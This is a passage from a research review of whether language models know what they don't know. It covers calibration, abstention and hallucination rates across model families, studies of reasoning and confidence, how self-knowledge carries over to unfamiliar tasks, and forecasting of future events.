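| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Right, if declining at random |
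|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 45% |
| GLM-4.6 | 27% | 69% | 4% | |
| GLM-5 | 27% | 25% | 48% | 15% |

GLM-5 gave 44 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GLM-4.6 and almost as many right ones. If the newer models had declined questions at random, they would have lost many right answers too. They probably know somewhat more than the older models, which could offset some of that loss, but they would have to know a great deal more to offset all of it. So they must be declining mainly questions they would have got wrong.

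The newer models clearly make better use of signs that they don't know something, but this doesn't show that they have better information about their own knowledge. GLM-4.6 almost never declined to answer, so it may have had similar signs and answered anyway. Size is an unlikely cause of the improvement, since larger models in the Qwen3.5 family didn't guess less. The developers' choices in post-training seem a likelier cause, because the changes in both the Gemini and GLM models were abrupt. Gemini 3.1 Pro directly followed Gemini 3 Pro, and GLM-4.7, which came between GLM-4.6 and GLM-5, still had a hallucination rate of 90%.

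### More reasoning: four studies, different answers

Several studies from 2025 tested whether reasoning models know their limits better, and their titles and abstracts seem to contradict each other.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four bases, each with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, so one row is probably a copying error. If either model is excluded, the count is 27 of 30.

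Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, it raised accuracy a little and ECE by much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since none of those answers was right, the increase means that the models became more confident in their mistakes.

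*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model avoided giving a definite answer. Two reasoning models had 24% lower recall on average than the ordinary models they came from. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to recall.

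*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of result in the same models. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to imitate long reasoning and another trained the same way and then with reinforcement learning.

| | Ordinary | Imitates reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths: accuracy | 10% | 66% | 51% |
| Competition maths: ECE | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
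| Competition maths: AUROC | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| SimpleQA: ECE | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA: AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Questions not attempted, two factual tests | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Reasoning training greatly improved discrimination in maths but did not change it on SimpleQA. It also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers on the factual tests, while accuracy barely improved.

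### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the kinds of question differ. A model solving a maths problem can check a step, try another method and notice when two results disagree. To test whether this kind of exploration is what helps, Yoon and colleagues removed the detours and second thoughts from a model's reasoning on trivia questions. Its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16 and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Removing only the part where the model discussed its own confidence had a much smaller effect. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning. Adding "Wait" to make a model reason longer did not reliably help, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

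Studies disagree about whether reasoning models are better calibrated on factual questions, where recalling an obscure fact offers less to check. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, was better calibrated than the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, while Zeng and colleagues found that it was worse. The difficulty of the questions explains most of this difference. On SimpleQA, which Zeng and colleagues used, the reasoning model's results imply an average confidence of roughly 77%. That would be close to its 73% accuracy on the trivia questions that Yoon and colleagues used, but it was right on only 7% of SimpleQA. The SimpleQA comparison is also slightly unfair to the reasoning model, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, and the ordinary model declined many of the questions it was least likely to know.

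The remaining disagreement comes from what studies measure. A model can state its confidence more accurately and still decline less often, because declining also depends on how sure it thinks it needs to be. Kirichenko and colleagues found that some reasoning models expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concluded that reasoning models recognise unsolvable problems internally but don't decline them. *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) reported that a two-sentence reminder that declining is allowed changed this behaviour markedly. The reminder contained no hints about the problem, so the models must already have noticed that something was missing.

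Post-training probably teaches models to answer even when they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced abstention. Such training encourages guessing in the same way as tests that count only right answers.

If so, the effect of reasoning should depend on how the developer trained the model. The March ranking from Jackson and colleagues, which lists many models with reasoning off and on, supports this.

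| | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Hallucination rate, off | Hallucination rate, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 38% | 90% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 25% | 93% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 46% | 76% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% | 34% | 48% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24% | 31% | 80% | 89% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% | 27% | 66% | 95% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.1 guess much less, but it made GLM-4.6 guess almost every time. On GLM-5, a later model from GLM-4.6's developer, reasoning lowered the hallucination rate from 44% to 34%. Reasoning therefore does not always cause the loss of abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

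### What has improved, and what nobody has tested

The evidence for improvement is strongest when models judge work they can check, such as a maths solution or a finished command-line task. Reasoning and greater capability both seem to help with this. Some model families have become much better at declining to answer, apparently because their developers trained for it, while others have hardly improved. The case for improvement is weakest when models predict whether they will complete a task. GLM-5.2 was far more capable than the 9-billion-parameter models, but its estimates were barely better than its average success rate at predicting which tasks it would complete.

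Most of this evidence comes from models much less capable than the current best. The reasoning studies used models from early 2025 or before. AA-Omniscience covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but it records only whether they answered, not how confident they were or what they would have said if made to answer. Outsiders can't train probes on these models because their developers don't release the activations. The terminal study's two tests need only text, so anyone with access to the newest commercial models could repeat them and also report the AUROC.

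## Does self-knowledge hold on unfamiliar questions and tasks?

Self-knowledge holds only partly on unfamiliar questions and tasks. When a model has learned to estimate its chance of answering one kind of question correctly, its estimates on another kind usually still separate right answers from wrong ones, but less well, and they can be much too high or too low on average. A wrong answer that the model gives every time is especially hard to detect.

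### Why confidence can fail on new material

Every confidence estimate relies on clues that went with success in the past. Researchers call material out of distribution when it differs from what the model or its confidence estimate learned from. The old clues can then mislead, for several reasons:

- A new subject. A model may have learned that it does well on history and badly on geometry, but this doesn't reveal how it will do on maritime law.
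- A new format. As Kim and Kang found, the same answer can have a very different token probability after a different prompt, so a cutoff chosen for one prompt may fail with another.
- A harder task. Confidence often falls by less than the success rate, as it did slightly on the harder command-line tasks and sharply on the harder software repairs.
- Events after the training data ends. The model can't have memorised the outcome, and some of the facts it learned may no longer be true.

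Rescaling can correct the average level of confidence if someone grades enough answers from the new material, but it can't restore lost discrimination.

### Predicting "I know" on new tasks

In an early systematic test, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a 52-billion-parameter base model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly, an estimate they called P(IK). They first had the model answer many trivia questions 30 times each and recorded the share of right answers for each question. They then added an output that gives a single number, and trained the whole model to predict that share from the question alone.

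P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows its results on other tasks and how much they improved with training on the first four tasks instead of trivia alone. Neither version was trained on the word problems. For the Brier score, a question counts as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of its attempts.

| | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
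|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.87 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.194 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.85 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to new tasks better than calibration did, most clearly on arithmetic. The trivia-trained model was better at separating sums it could do from those it couldn't than at making the same distinction for trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse because its overall confidence level was off. It was underconfident on most new tasks. On the stories, it gave almost every passage a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

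Training on more tasks helped everywhere, including on the word problems. But the model was still poorly calibrated on those problems, because it went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used only questions without any added information. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On the word problems, P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints written for a different problem lowered it.

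To check whether the estimates reflect only how hard a question is in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on those the other model got right. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. P(IK) therefore contains only a little information specific to each model, which fits what later studies found with probes.

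### Accuracy on familiar topics, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* that what a model learns when it trains to predict its own success depends on how close a question is to the training material. They trained ten small open-weight models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without any working.

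Because each answer is a single letter, the researchers could read two quantities from the token probabilities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whether or not the favoured option is right:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often. An invented example with four options shows how the two can differ:

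| How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer ten times out of ten | 100% | 1 |
| The same wrong answer ten times out of ten | 0% | 1 |
| The right answer half the time, one wrong answer the other half | 50% | 0.5 |
| All four options equally often | 25% | 0 |

A model whose confidence depends on how consistent its answers are will be as confident in its answer to the second question as in its answer to the first. It will be least confident on the last question, although it does better on that question than on the second.

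Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, even though the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. Some of this gain may come from measuring confidence differently, since the researchers asked the models for a written number before training and used a probe on their activations afterwards.

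On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81), and its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training material. For the arithmetic test, the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications but were tested on easy multiplications. The medical test covered topics, such as ophthalmology, that were missing from the training set. Two other results support their explanation. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine and academic subjects, their confidence switched to tracking consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency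 more as the questions became less similar to the training set.

The models' confidence came to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. On the academic and medical questions, it never came to follow accuracy on new topics. With enough training, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The models seem to have learned a record of their past results, which an outside observer could also learn.

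Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 on medical questions. But anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate consistency directly, so this kind of training may add little on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions. The models were also small, and the results may not extend to larger ones or to models that reason before answering.

### Errors that never vary

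*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy detected other errors in that study with an AUROC of 0.88, but self-consistent ones with only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers to the same question match more often. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five sets of questions with reasoning switched on and off, taking eight answers to each question. Two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

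Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking the same question again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

Turning on reasoning could reverse the meaning of a confidence signal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi also combined six signals using results from one set of maths problems, but the combination gave no benefit on the other four sets.

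### Does trained confidence carry over?

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately on academic questions, word problems and trivia. They measured how often each model's sampled answers agreed, then trained the model to state the accuracy that usually went with that level of agreement. On new word problems, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Both models also improved, though by less, on medicine, law and common misconceptions, which the training had not covered.

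Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to state its confidence as a number did not reliably make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on these choices did not reliably improve the stated numbers either. Training on both tasks gave broader gains. A model can apparently learn to answer one form of confidence question without learning a more general skill.

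In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before and after reasoning. The model attempted each training problem 32 times. The first estimate earned the highest reward when it matched the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second when it matched the outcome of that attempt. Like other calibration rewards, this one also included points for right answers.

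The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems. They then tested both, without further training, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table shows the results for the confidence the models stated after reasoning.

| | Accuracy | ECE, before training | ECE, after | AUROC, before training | AUROC, after |
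|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: maths | 78% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 7B: GPQA | 38% | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 7B: TriviaQA | 63% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 7B: SimpleQA | 5% | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 30B: maths | 82% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 30B: GPQA | 58% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 30B: TriviaQA | 57% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 30B: SimpleQA | 5% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

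Calibration carried over well to science and trivia. But on GPQA, the smaller model's confidence fell without becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving its accuracy, 38%, as its confidence in every answer. The larger model clearly improved on this measure, scoring 0.205 compared with 0.244.

Both models did badly on SimpleQA. The larger one stated about 45% confidence on average but was right only 5% of the time. A competing method, which trained a single number towards a mixture of the two targets, had a lower ECE (0.37) and a better Brier score on the same benchmark, but its AUROC was only 0.60.

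The confidence that the larger model stated before reasoning was much less useful. It averaged 88% on SimpleQA and 89% on GPQA, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Even on maths, it averaged 94% for right answers and 91% for wrong ones, so the model had learned little about predicting its own success that could carry over to other tasks. It had also trained on this first estimate alone for only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the smaller model. The smaller model did somewhat better. On trivia, its first estimate averaged 64% for questions it got right and 51% for those it got wrong.

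### Forecasting events after the training data ends

Forecasts provide a stricter test, because a model can't recall the outcome of an event that happened after its training. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models to predict the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. All the questions resolved in October and November 2025.

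| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when at least 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

All five models were overconfident, by 5 to 16 points. Their confidence was also a weak indicator of which forecasts would be right. The published averages imply that each model was only about 2 to 7 points more confident in its right forecasts than in its wrong ones.

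Nel also reports a much higher ECE for GPT-5.2 than for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. This comparison is unreliable because the prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It answered "no" to 231 questions, yet gave a number below 50% only once. If it was 90% sure of "no" and wrote 90, the scoring treated this as a 90% probability of "yes".

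*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, another betting market, without letting them search for information. On the later half of the questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183. A forecast that always gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216, so the model had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The three other Claude models scored between 0.186 and 0.192, but their training data, which ends after the study's dividing line of June 2025, may include some of the outcomes. Of the two older Qwen models, one did no better than the constant forecast and the other did worse.

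Systems that search the news and combine several forecasts do much better. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

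Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison with people because the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that professional forecasters had led in every live comparison the platform had run up to May 2026.

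Good scores on ForecastBench's market questions also don't necessarily show self-knowledge. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, so a system could score well by copying it, without any idea of what it knows. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it.

Correcting the overall level of confidence also improves forecasts of future events. Metaculus found that rescaling AI systems' probabilities improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that includes such a correction. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but trailed market prices on a harder set of questions.

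### When there is no frequency to check

Each of these tests compares confidence with how often something happened. This works even for one-off events if there are enough of them. But the result describes those events, and it applies to a new situation only if that situation is similar to them.

Suppose an AI system is about to take control of a power grid during a kind of failure that has never happened before, and it gives itself a 95% chance of success. It may have succeeded in 95% of routine operations, 60% of simulated emergencies and 20% of tasks unlike any it had seen. All three are real success rates, but the data can't determine which one applies to this failure. More simulations would make the 60% figure more precise without showing how closely the simulations resemble the real failure.

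The outcome wouldn't show whether the system is well calibrated either. Even a well-calibrated system fails at one in twenty of the tasks it gives a 95% chance of success. A failure would still be some evidence of overconfidence, since it is ten times as likely if the true chance of success was 50%, but that evidence would come only after the harm had happened.

Yax and colleagues suggest that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible in principle, partly because a firmly held false belief may leave no internal sign that it is false. They also argue that a system with limited memory may not have room for a complete description of its own limits. The second argument is weaker, because a short rule such as "I know nothing that happened after June 2025" can cover many questions.

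A more practical safeguard would be to measure how different a new question is from any in past tests, and to pass the most different ones to a person. This would catch questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it could miss a familiar question whose answer has changed. "What is the speed limit on this road?" looks the same the day after the limit changes, and a model that learned the old limit would be just as confident.
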